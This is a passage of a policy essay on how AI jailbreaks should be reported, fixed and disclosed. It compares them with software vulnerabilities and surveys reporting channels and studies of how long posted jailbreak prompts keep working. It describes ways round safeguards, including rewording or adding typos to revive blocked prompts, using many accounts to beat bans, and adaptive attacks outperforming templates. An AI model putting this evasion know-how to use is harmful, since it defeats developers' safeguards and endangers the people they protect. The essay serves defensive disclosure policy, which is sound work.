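A deadline also works only if the finder will enforce it. Anthropic admits that it still hasn't published some high- and critical-severity reports that are past its own 90-day limit, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic may have good reasons, since publishing an unfixed flaw in someone's software is unpleasant, but a vendor who knows this can take the threat of publication less seriously.

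Jailbreak finders who sign an NDA can't threaten to publish. If Arora's result for software carries over, this will make developers slower to fix jailbreaks. It may not carry over completely, because a software vendor worries about angering customers whose machines are exposed, whereas a jailbreak mostly endangers people who aren't the developer's customers.

### What counts as a flaw

The CVE system defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A jailbreak harms none of these in the ordinary sense, because the attacker doesn't read anyone's files or break anything, and only gets the model to give help it could always have given. Cattell and colleagues found in 2024 that MITRE recognised only two CVEs for machine-learning systems. When researchers found a way to fool Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC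 published a note about the flaw, but it got no CVE number.

They propose a wider word, "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour outside what the developer designed the model to do. This definition covers jailbreaks, but it depends on the developer having written down what the model is for. It also covers ordinary mistakes, which every model makes. They give the example of a spam filter, where a report that one unwanted email got through is nearly useless, as perhaps are a thousand such reports, but a report of an easy way to get any email through is valuable. Bounty programmes make the same distinction when they refuse one-off failures and pay for universal jailbreaks.

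People in software also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Calif recounts how the PHP project decided in 2017 to stop treating memory errors in one of its functions as security vulnerabilities, reasoning that programmers were never supposed to pass the function untrusted data. PHP would still fix the errors, but without urgency or CVE numbers. An AI developer that says a jailbreak reached only harmless material is similarly narrowing what counts as a vulnerability, and it may or may not be right.

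Disputes over whether a jailbreak is a flaw strengthen the case for earlier publication. A developer that rejects a report on the grounds that it describes no flaw no longer has a reason to ask the finder to keep quiet. A finder who still thinks the prompt is dangerous can publish the disagreement and the success rate but withhold the prompt.

### Whether the result reproduces

Most software flaws behave the same way each time under the same conditions, while most jailbreaks work only some of the time. PHP was a partial exception among software, since many of the exploits in circulation worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Cattell and colleagues write that machine-learning flaws have to pass a statistical threshold before they count, and that a model has no clear line between exploited and unexploited states.

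A jailbreak that works only some of the time is easy to dismiss. If it succeeds on 5% of attempts, a reviewer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no success and may close the report, while an attacker with a script will probably get an answer within a few dozen tries. Finders can guard against this by reporting the success rate and the number of attempts. Collecting these takes an afternoon, so the time needed for measurement doesn't justify a long embargo.

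The bigger difference is whether outsiders can reproduce the flaw after it is fixed. Anyone can still download the version of PHP from before 21 October and confirm that the flaw was there. When a developer changes the safeguards on a hosted model, the old combination of model and safeguards is no longer available. Users often can't tell which version they were using, and Cattell and colleagues note that nobody outside the developer can reproduce the problem after the fix. A finder who keeps quiet until then has only transcripts, which a sceptic can call fake.

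Evidence of how often a model fails can be lost once the developer fixes the problem, which favours publishing such claims earlier, or at least having someone else verify them earlier. A finder could ask a government institute or another research group to repeat the test before reporting the jailbreak, then publish the joint result with them after the fix. The prompt can stay private throughout. Software researchers rarely need such an arrangement because their evidence remains available after a fix.

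### What a fix consists of

Cattell and colleagues say developers can deal with a fault in a model by retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for. These options are slow and expensive, and developers rarely use them against a single jailbreak. They mostly change the layers around the model, which is quicker.

The developer's first step is to run the technique on many forbidden questions to learn how widely it works and which layer of defense failed. If the model answered and the output classifier passed the answer, the developer has two failures to investigate. The quickest measures are to block the exact prompt and ban the accounts using it. These stop people who paste the prompt unchanged, but anyone who rewords it may get through.

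A better repair is to train a classifier on the technique. The developer has a language model write many variations of the reported examples, and adds harmless requests that look similar so that the classifier learns the difference. The developer then tests the classifier on variations held out of training, and on ordinary traffic to count the harmless requests it now blocks. The developer can also include the technique in the next model's refusal training, which takes longer but may hold up better.

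A classifier scores each exchange and blocks those above a threshold, so catching more attacks usually means blocking more harmless requests, as happened with Anthropic's fix for the Amazon technique. If a model handles ten million requests a day, mistakenly blocking even another 0.1% of them affects 10,000 requests.

A jailbreak fix can also leave some chance that repeated attempts will succeed, whereas a correct software patch stops the hundredth attempt as surely as the first. Suppose that a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and that attempts are independent. An attacker then has an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 tries. If the developer bans any account after ten blocked attempts, each account has slightly less than a 10% chance of success, and the attacker needs about seven accounts for even odds. The fix therefore depends partly on bans and monitoring, and it is weaker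 if accounts are cheap.

A software fix can involve much more than one corrected line, however. The PHP repair changed 390 files. PHP now records that a request has exceeded its limit, lets the current step finish and raises the error at the next safe point. Programmers had to check so much code because many functions relied on the old behaviour. Like a classifier, the fix had drawbacks, which the team had worried about for two years. But it removed the dangerous jump, and an attacker can't bring that back by rewording the input.

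Training a classifier to block a jailbreak takes days or weeks, so an embargo on disclosing that the jailbreak exists can be short, probably shorter than the 90 days that suited software. Because the classifier won't fully fix the problem, the finder has reason to withhold the prompt itself for much longer.

### Whether a few examples can block a class

Google thinks disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted in Barton-Cooper and Gleave). Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. The disagreement matters because Google's position determines whether outsiders can usefully report jailbreaks of Gemini.

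Google is partly talking about a different task from Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google is right about the underlying weakness, since an engineer can't work out from a single report how to correct everything a model has learned about when to refuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are talking about techniques the developer already knows about. Developers have a fairly good record of fixing these, as with Anthropic's fix for the Amazon technique and OpenAI's for the best attack from its own automated search.

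Their argument depends heavily on the word "class", but they don't say how wide a class a few examples can cover. A classifier trained on one trick can be expected to catch the same trick in different words, and perhaps in another language, but there is no particular reason to expect it to catch a different trick. There is also some evidence against their argument. Pliny apparently reused one approach on several OpenAI models, and a researcher says that a technique still worked on Claude after Anthropic had marked it resolved. Neither case proves that the developer tried and failed to block the class, since it may have blocked only the reported prompts or done nothing.

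The PHP case is a reason to be cautious about claims that a problem needs long-term work. In 2024, PHP's engineers had a reasonable argument that the fix was too hard to coordinate, but when it became urgent in 2026, they coordinated it in ten weeks. Some of the difficulty was a lack of priority. The comparison is limited because the PHP team had one mistaken design to replace, and a jailbroken model has no equivalent place to make the repair.

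Google's conclusion wouldn't follow even if all its points were right. A developer doing years of research on safeguards needs good attacks for testing, and outsiders could provide them. Google's view also makes a long embargo hard to justify. If a fix is years away, 90 days of silence achieves nothing, and the finder might as well publish the success rate now and withhold the prompt indefinitely. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, the developer needs only a few weeks. Neither view supports the open-ended silence that the bounty NDAs impose.

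### Whether variants survive

Once a software flaw is patched, publishing its details is fairly safe for people who have installed the patch. Attackers may study the flaw and look for similar mistakes nearby, but they have to find a new one. After a jailbreak is fixed, however, a reader can still rework the published technique or try it on another company's model. This is a reason to keep the technique and the prompt secret for longer than software researchers would consider reasonable for an old flaw.

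Fixing a jailbreak on a hosted model, however, reveals less than patching software. A software vendor has to ship the repaired code, and skilled attackers compare it with the old version to see what changed. The probes of the OCaml website and the complaint against Chainguard both came from this. A software embargo also has to end soon after the patch, because skilled attackers can already find the flaw and users who haven't updated need a warning. A developer can replace the classifier on a hosted model without showing it to anyone. Attackers who used the jailbreak notice only that it no longer works, and those who didn't know about it learn nothing.

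A developer can fix a jailbreak without telling anyone outside the company, and loses nothing by waiting to publish the details. This removes a pressure that has pushed software vendors to be open about their flaws. The public will hear about these fixes only if someone requires disclosure, through a bounty's terms or a law.

### Who installs the fix

A software flaw can stay open for years after the vendor releases a patch, on machines whose owners never update them. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them disclosed versions so old that PHP no longer supplies patches, and only 85,000 were on the newest releases available before the emergency. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the fix. Routine updates are slow too. A separate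 RAND report found that minor updates arrive on average every 20 days for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems.

Anthropic's second waiting period, the 30 days between a software patch and the full technical details, gives users time to install the patch. Hosted models don't need this delay, because the developer's change reaches every customer at once. This is the clearest case for earlier publication. Once the fix is live and the developer has tested it, a general account can follow the same day.

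No one can force a fix onto copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Ablon and Bogart call a software flaw "immortal" when the vendor no longer maintains the code, so the flaw will never be fixed. A jailbreak of a downloaded model is immortal in this sense from the day of release, so an embargo has no natural end date, and the finder has to decide separately whether to disclose each level of detail. The finder has little reason to delay saying that the model is vulnerable, but may have a strong reason never to publish the prompt, unless the model is too weak for its answers to matter or equally good prompts are already widely available.

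The owner of an old PHP server is the likely victim of an attack and wants the patch, even if they are slow to install it, whereas a person who uses a jailbreak is the attacker and will avoid the patch if possible. Full disclosure always relied on users who want the patch. When the PHP flaws became public, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline until they could update them. The people a jailbreak endangers can rarely protect themselves in that way, so the public benefits less from early details of a jailbreak than from those of a software flaw.

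### How many developers have to act

One team repairs a flaw in PHP, and distributors such as Chainguard pass the repair on. A single repair also served everyone for Heartbleed, a more widespread 2014 flaw in an encryption library used by millions of websites. Jailbreaks can work on several companies' models that share no code, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out, so several organisations may have to act. Each has to build its own classifier and decide how many harmless requests it is willing to block. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on a shared reporting system for AI flaws, notes that flaws requiring action from several organisations are also difficult to handle under software's disclosure rules.

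Publishing the technique after the first company's fix would expose all the others, which favours secrecy until the slowest has finished. But every company told about the jailbreak could leak it. If each had a 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak among ten companies would be about 18%. PHP's secret came out in several places on the same day, after many organisations had learned of it.

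Waiting for the slowest developer also lets one that never replies block disclosure. SpaceXAI's silence could have kept Barton-Cooper's finding unpublished indefinitely, even after every other company had fixed the problem. Software researchers adopted disclosure deadlines because some vendors ignored their reports. For a jailbreak that works on many models, the deadline would have to run for all the developers at once, from the day each of them received the report.

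## Passing a report on to other developers and governments

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder usually has to tell each company separately. *FLARE-AI* compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Eight have some provision for coordinating with other organisations, but the paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could have the same weakness. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has seven fields, and MITRE's has 53. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that telling a dozen organisations might take a finder a day or more of filling in forms. A finder who has signed a bounty NDA may not be free to tell the others.

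The developer that receives a report could pass it on in minutes but has little commercial reason to help a competitor look secure. Some developers have agreed to share what they know through an industry group. Researchers have proposed that an independent body pass reports on, and one think tank has proposed that the US government do it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The agreement covers flaws in frontier models, threats such as attackers trying to break into them, and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, which gives jailbreaks as its first example of a flaw. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the six participating companies are Amazon, Anthropic,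 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they may use a rival's information for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security. A member could use a jailbreak to strengthen its own classifiers or test its own models, but presumably not to advertise that a competitor had failed.

The agreement permits members to share jailbreaks but apparently doesn't oblige them to. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and "jailbreak repositories", which had helped them improve their defences. The word "repositories" suggests collections of prompts, which are useful for training classifiers, but it doesn't show that members warn each other within days when someone reports a new technique.

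The Forum publishes no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks members have shared, how soon after discovery, or whether anyone fixed a model as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much members use the channel. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of techniques exchanged or the typical delay before sharing, so safety is a weak reason to keep them secret.

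Some outside evidence suggests that members use the channel. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own model. Distillation harms the companies themselves, so they have a strong reason to cooperate against it. They may be slower to share jailbreaks, which mostly endanger other people.

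Membership is also narrow. Just Security, a law and policy publication, points out that SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, is not a member and that no startups or smaller companies are. The Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models are not members either. Even if a member promptly shared a cross-model jailbreak with the others, SpaceXAI would have to hear about it from someone else. The Forum has said it wants to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, but in May 2026 it still described this as future work.

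### FLARE-AI and the CERT Coordination Center

Longpre, Appel and their co-authors proposed in 2025 that an independent Disclosure Coordination Center receive reports and send them to everyone who could act on them. Products often contain another company's model without the public knowing, so a finder can't work out alone who needs a warning. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* describes the centre as a sort of public clearing house of known flaws. A public list would suit flaws that users can avoid once they know about them, such as bad mental health advice. A working jailbreak would need to be handled privately first, and the prompt might never belong on the list.

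Nobody has set up the centre, but on 1 July 2026 an overlapping group of researchers released FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a tool that does part of its job. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the tool ends the normal process and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

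Everyone else fills in six required fields and can add up to about 30. The extra fields matter to developers because a report that names only "Claude", for instance, doesn't tell staff which version to test, or whether to test it on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or in another company's product. FLARE-AI converts the answers into a standard machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the models the finder named. The finder chooses who receives the file, and can also download it without sending it to anyone.

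One possible recipient is CERT/CC, which has long coordinated software disclosures. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports arrive in VINCE, its vulnerability-handling platform. CERT/CC's experts and a specialist AI team review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes, though a note is more likely because few jailbreaks fit the CVE definition of a vulnerability.

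CERT/CC's review could matter more than the automatic routing. A finder who has tried a jailbreak only on GPT will name only GPT, and FLARE-AI cannot detect that it also works on Gemini. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute and advised the project, similarly notes that some finders notice a problem in one system but don't check others. CERT/CC could test the other models if it had the staff and the developers' permission to run forbidden requests.

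At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, although people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on the design. Its developers tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. The tests showed where the form was confusing. The developers left it to later research to determine whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

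The official channels have split. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC)'s *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA takes reports only through its own new platform, VINCE-NT, after 17 November 2026. CERT/CC keeps the older platform. A finder who wants both organizations to act on a jailbreak now has to make sure the report reaches each of them.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

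Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third-party organisation to take reports all year round from users and outside researchers and pass them on. It would also check who the submitters were and have them sign an NDA covering only prompts and harmful outputs. Identity checks make sense for people who will handle weapons material or receive money, but they would put off finders who value their anonymity. Only three of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey let people report anonymously. A clearing house could accept a report from anyone and check identity only if the finder asked for payment or access to other material.

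The clearing house would then grade the jailbreak against a single rubric, drawn up with the developers, and outside specialists would check any output that seemed to meet it. Developers would no longer make the final decision on reports about their own products. A cross-model jailbreak would still need a separate grade for each model, because the same prompt may get dangerous help from a strong model and nothing of value from a weak one. The clearing house would therefore have to run the prompt on every model, and to do so without having its accounts banned, it would need the cooperation of the companies whose models it is grading.

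Next, it would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. It could also host shared datasets for training classifiers. Each developer that hears of a technique now has to generate its own variations on it. Shared datasets would save the smaller companies a lot of work, though each would still have to train its own classifier.

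After the embargo, the clearing house would help the finder publish with credit and pay them a bounty from a fund that the participating developers supported. With separate bounties, the finder of a cross-model jailbreak may be unable to enter one company's programme after entering another's. A common fund would remove that conflict but invite free riding, because the clearing house couldn't sensibly withhold a warning from a developer that hadn't contributed when doing so would harm the people at risk. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since five companies splitting a prize the size of OpenAI's $50,000 biology prize would pay $10,000 each.

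Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearing house to publish how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long the fixes take. The number of jailbreaks would be the least reliable of these figures, because testers concentrate on famous new models, and a model that nobody attacks would look safe. Time to fix is a fairer measure, and bounty programmes don't currently publish it.

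### What governments hear

The US government already has a clearing house for software vulnerabilities, but it wasn't designed for jailbreaks. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, told the Treasury to form it within 30 days, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Its job is to coordinate scanning for vulnerabilities, confirm them, and help distribute patches. The order deals with flaws that AI can find in other software and doesn't mention ways around a model's own safeguards. If a criminal used a jailbroken model to find a hole in a bank's systems, the clearing house's remit would cover only the hole.

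The administration announced the clearing house, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it was already operating and based in the Treasury. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate, with no power to order companies to fix flaws, and notes that officials hadn't explained how they would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, though they expected some help with deciding what to patch first.

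Officials could use existing infrastructure to extend Gold Eagle to jailbreaks. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that it was set up inside VINCE, the same platform that FLARE-AI feeds. But most of Gold Eagle's work would be irrelevant, because only a handful of developers have to fix a jailbreak of hosted models, whereas thousands of organisations have to install a software patch and need help setting priorities.

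Another part of the order sets up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Government testers might find jailbreaks in that time, but the order directs them to measure the models' hacking abilities, and it creates no procedure for reports that come in after release.

Anthropic's promise comes closest to such a procedure. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Anthropic promised to quickly notify the appropriate US officials of "significant jailbreaks" and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it built in response so that the government could test them. It also agreed to take part in the new clearing house. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and it says the Amazon technique would rate only CJS-0 on its draft severity scale. It could therefore have kept this promise in June without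 telling officials about the jailbreak that alarmed them. A commitment to report everything above an agreed grade, with a one-line list of the rest, would leave less to the company's judgement.

The promise covers only the US government. People in other countries also use Fable 5, and their governments depend on their own testers, if they have any, or on the US government to pass the warning along.

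CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA receive reports of new jailbreaks directly. The agencies would reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models across the industry, grade it, share the findings within the US government and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. In June, such a process would have given officials their own comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models before they acted.

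Testing every model would show which ones a jailbreak affects, even if the finder had tried only one. But the proposal lists sharing information across the government as a duty, and doesn't list warning the other developers whose models failed. The monthly meetings would be too slow for those warnings. The proposal also sets no deadline for authorising disclosure, so a finder could wait as long as under a bounty NDA.

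The NSA would also be an awkward recipient because it gathers foreign intelligence as well as defending American systems, and US agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret to exploit them. The NSA would have little use for a jailbreak of an American developer's model, since it can ask for access to the model. A jailbreak of a foreign company's model might be more useful to it if the company never learned of the jailbreak. CAISI has no spying role, so it would be a safer place to send reports.

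| Arrangement | Who gets a jailbreak report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The other member companies, if a member shares it | Running since March 2025 |
| FLARE-AI | Recipients the finder selects, including CERT/CC | Demonstration launched July 2026, with few recipients connected |
| Gold Eagle | Nobody, since it handles software flaws | Running since July 2026 |
| Anthropic's promise | US officials, if Anthropic thinks it significant | Commitment made June 2026 |
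| Disclosure Coordination Center | Everyone who could act on it | Proposed in 2025 |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house | All affected developers and relevant governments | Proposed August 2026 |
| CNAS process | CAISI and the NSA | Proposed June 2026 |

### A store of working attacks

Any organisation that collects unfixed jailbreaks is an attractive target for theft. The *FLARE-AI* paper acknowledges this and responds that its tool keeps no central copy of reports to steal, but the recipients still hold copies. CERT/CC has to keep a report while it works on it, and the Forum's members already hold one another's jailbreak repositories.

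The training data in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house would be the best target for thieves, because it would contain many working variations of each technique. Fixes on hosted models would reduce its value, but a thief could still use it against open-weight models and any developer that was slow to respond. The clearing house could limit the damage by testing models first and sending the prompt only to developers whose models failed. Developers that wanted only to check an existing classifier could submit it for testing, so the clearing house would not have to send them the examples.

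If one form sends a report to a dozen companies, a careless or malicious sender can easily waste the time of all of them, and AI can write plausible reports in bulk. A reviewer such as CERT/CC could filter out bad reports, but this would also delay reports of genuine jailbreaks.

### Companies that stay out

No existing arrangement can make a developer take part. SpaceXAI never gave Barton-Cooper a personal reply, and a clearing house writing to the same address might not get one either. But it would have more influence than a lone finder because it could publish which companies hadn't responded, alongside the repair times of those that had.

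Worries about liability could also keep developers from joining, since a report from an official body is harder to ignore than a finder's email. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing a finding voluntarily can trigger a legal duty to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan to notify governments and developers together could have this effect, unless the law distinguished reports to the clearing house from reportable incidents. The incentive is real, though the Forum is an industry body with an interest in lighter duties.

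Fear of competitors is a weaker excuse for not sharing. The Forum lists competitive disadvantage among the things that discourage sharing, and a developer might well dislike telling competitors how somebody broke its model. An independent body could hide which company first received the report, but that would give little protection because anyone who has the technique can try it on a competitor's public product within minutes. Staying silent also gives little protection, since a competitor's own testers may find the technique anyway.

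Competition law is a more serious concern. Authorities are suspicious of rivals who exchange information, and Just Security argues that uncertainty about the rules deters AI companies from useful cooperation. The Forum says its legal arrangements keep its members within the law. Sharing a jailbreak's technical details shouldn't be hard to defend, since they reveal nothing about prices or customers. Agreements on how to respond are riskier, particularly if companies jointly decide when a model is safe enough to sell. The common bounty fund could also be a problem, because developers who agreed on what to pay for a jailbreak would be competing buyers fixing a price. An independent clearing house could avoid this by setting the payments itself and leaving each developer free to offer more.

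## Whether bounties and private reporting slow the spread to casual users

Developers who pay for jailbreaks, or ask people to report them privately, assume that fewer casual users will get a working prompt as a result. No published study appears to have tested this directly, either by comparing how far jailbreaks spread with and without a bounty, or by following similar techniques, some reported and some posted, to see which reached more people. Researchers have measured parts of the problem, such as how well old prompts work on newer models and how many techniques work on a model at once. A simple model shows how much each part matters.

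### A model of exposure

Suppose somebody finds a jailbreak of a hosted model and reports it privately, and the developer fixes it after F days. In the meantime, other people may find the same technique and post it. Let r be the rate at which that happens, so r = 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance each day. Exposure is the number of days on which a casual user could copy a working prompt, which is zero if nobody posts the technique before the fix.

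The chance that somebody posts it before the fix is 1 − e^(−rF). If they post it on day t, casual users have F − t days to use it. Averaging over every possible day gives an expected exposure, in days, of

F − (1 − e^(−rF))/r

When rF is small, the exposure is about rF²/2, where F is the time to a fix, so doubling F makes the exposure about four times as long. A slow developer gives other finders more time to post and leaves their prompts working for longer.

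The following values are invented. If r is 0.02 and the fix takes 14 days, there is a 24% chance that somebody posts the technique before the fix, and the expected exposure is 1.8 days. If the fix takes 90 days, the chance is 83% and the expected exposure is 48 days. If the finder instead posts the jailbreak immediately, and the publicity makes the developer fix it in 3 days, the exposure is 3 days. With these values, private reporting leads to less exposure than immediate posting only if the private fix takes less than about 18 days.

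| Rate of posting, r | Posted before a 14-day fix | Exposure, 14-day fix | Posted before a 90-day fix | Exposure, 90-day fix | Fix time at which posting becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7% | 0.5 days | 36% | 18 days | 36 days |
| 0.02 | 24% | 1.8 days | 83% | 48 days | 18 days |
| 0.1 | 75% | 6.5 days | Nearly 100% | 80 days | 9 days |

This comparison assumes that the developer rushes out a fix when the original finder posts the jailbreak but keeps to its 90-day schedule when a stranger posts the same one. A developer that watches X would presumably react to both. If it fixes the jailbreak within 3 days of anybody's post, the expected exposure after a private report is at most 3 days multiplied by the chance that somebody posts it before the scheduled fix, or 0.7 days for the 14-day fix and 2.5 days for the 90-day fix. Private reporting then leads to less exposure than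 public posting however slow the developer is, because that chance is always below one.

The case for posting therefore depends on the developer ignoring private reports and strangers' posts but acting on this finder's post. That may happen if the finder is famous, as Pliny is. Otherwise, a developer that would ignore a stranger's post will probably ignore the finder's too.

The model also implies that private reporting can prevent no more exposure than a public post would have caused, so the most important number to know is how long posted jailbreaks keep working. If developers really fix them in 3 days, a private report prevents at most 3 days of exposure. If they last 100 days, a private report followed by a 14-day fix prevents about 98.

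### How long posted prompts last

The most detailed evidence is from the first year of ChatGPT. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked on ChatGPT for all of that time.

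The researchers also ran the prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The main families of prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version and 67.1% on the June version, so OpenAI had done almost nothing effective against them in more than three months. On the November version, the rate fell to 10.3%. If posted jailbreaks of current models lasted as long as those did, private reporting would help a great deal.

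OpenAI's November safeguard seems to have recognised the prompts, since the model refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question was placed inside one. That makes the safeguard easy to get around, and the researchers found that rewording the prompts or adding typing errors made many of them work again. Typing errors in 10% of its words raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%. Across all the prompts, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method of rewording. Anyone can make typing errors, so a casual user whose prompt has stopped working can sometimes get it working again, though many will give up at the first refusal.

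Developers can do much better than that safeguard. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. To imitate newcomers copying whatever was popular, it drew prompts from archived pages of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on prompts, and picked those with more votes more often. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A detector retrained every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, missed only 0.3% and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

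Popular prompts therefore changed slowly enough for weekly updates to keep up, so fixing this kind of jailbreak in about a week is technically realistic. The study assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, and it covered only single-message jailbreaks written by hand. It doesn't show that any developer updates its classifiers that often.

Newer studies have looked at posted prompts without following them over time. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) gathered 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, 43% of them from Discord, and tested 71 variations of each on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet, but with about 14,000 attempts per model, that is still some 280 successes per model on average. The system was designed to retest prompts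 after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which would have shown how quickly posted prompts stop working, but the paper reports a single snapshot and leaves the retesting for later.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared four families of attack on that year's strongest models, and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges ruled the answer harmful. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded in 5.0% of attempts on Fable 5 and 8.5% on Opus 4.8. Fixed templates, the kind of prompt people copy, did worst. This fits the result from Anthropic's outside tester, which tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and found that none worked.

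In the same study, however, an attack that rewords the request persuasively and sends it once, without adapting, succeeded in 0.4% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1, a later version. A new version can therefore be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. If a technique the developer had already fixed works again on a new version, the earlier private report has only delayed the exposure.

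None of this supports the invented figure of 3 days. Jailbreak prompts kept working for months in 2023, and copied templates now work poorly against the best-defended models, but nobody has published how many days developers take to block a jailbreak after it is posted.

### How long developers take after a private report

The evidence also comes from a handful of cases. Anthropic took about two weeks to train a classifier against the Amazon technique, slightly less than the 18-day break-even point. But its newest product was offline at the time, and a report from an unknown hobbyist would probably get less attention.

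At the other extreme, some developers were still releasing models vulnerable to Barton-Cooper's template months after learning of it. If a fix takes 300 days, r is 0.02 and the developer ignores posts as well as reports, the expected exposure is about 250 days. The finder's choice between posting and reporting privately then hardly matters, because casual users end up with a working prompt either way. Posting would help only if it got the developer to act.

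### How often someone else posts the same technique

No one has measured r, the daily rate at which others independently find the same flaw, for jailbreaks, but software gives some idea of the range. The rate is about 0.0001 a day for privately held exploits, based on RAND's figure, and about 0.0025 a day for the Android flaws that Herr and colleagues counted, over their first 60 days. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* found that rates also differ a good deal between types of software flaw. At RAND's rate, private reporting would limit the spread to casual users more than public posting followed by a 3-day fix, as long as the developer fixed the privately reported jailbreak in less than about eight months.

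Jailbreaks are probably easier to rediscover than most software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Pliny arrived at similar prompts independently, and five other companies reportedly found a workaround in Fable 5 when Amazon did. FAR.AI's tests also support this. Timm and colleagues compared combinations assembled by their experienced tester with combinations drawn at random by a program, on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the ten pairings of model and field, the two methods' success rates rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The tester got more out of the same weak points but did not find different ones. If skill mostly makes people faster at finding the same weaknesses, people working separately will often find the same ones.

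FAR.AI's 67 building blocks make more than 100 million valid combinations, so the chance that two people find the same one is negligible. But they are likely to rely on the same underlying idea, because there are only 23 basic ways of presenting the request. A developer that blocks one combination can expect somebody to post another version of the same idea soon. If a fix covers the whole idea, r should count every version of it. If a fix covers only one prompt, the model underestimates exposure, because it assumes exposure ends on day F, when other versions still work.

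The model also treats r as constant, though the number of people trying to break an AI model is highest in the days after its launch. A technique reported in launch week is more likely to appear on X before the fix than one reported six months later. Leaks from the developer or anyone else who received the report would also raise r.

Many people who find jailbreaks don't post them. Shen and colleagues traced a family of prompts they called "Anarchy", which began on Discord and took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Members had asked one another not to spread the prompts, so that the prompts would keep working. These members also didn't report the jailbreak, and a bounty could have persuaded them to do so only if it was worth more to them than using the jailbreak. Skilled testers who could break a model within hours, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute,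 don't post what they find either. Experts may therefore rediscover jailbreaks often even though few get posted.

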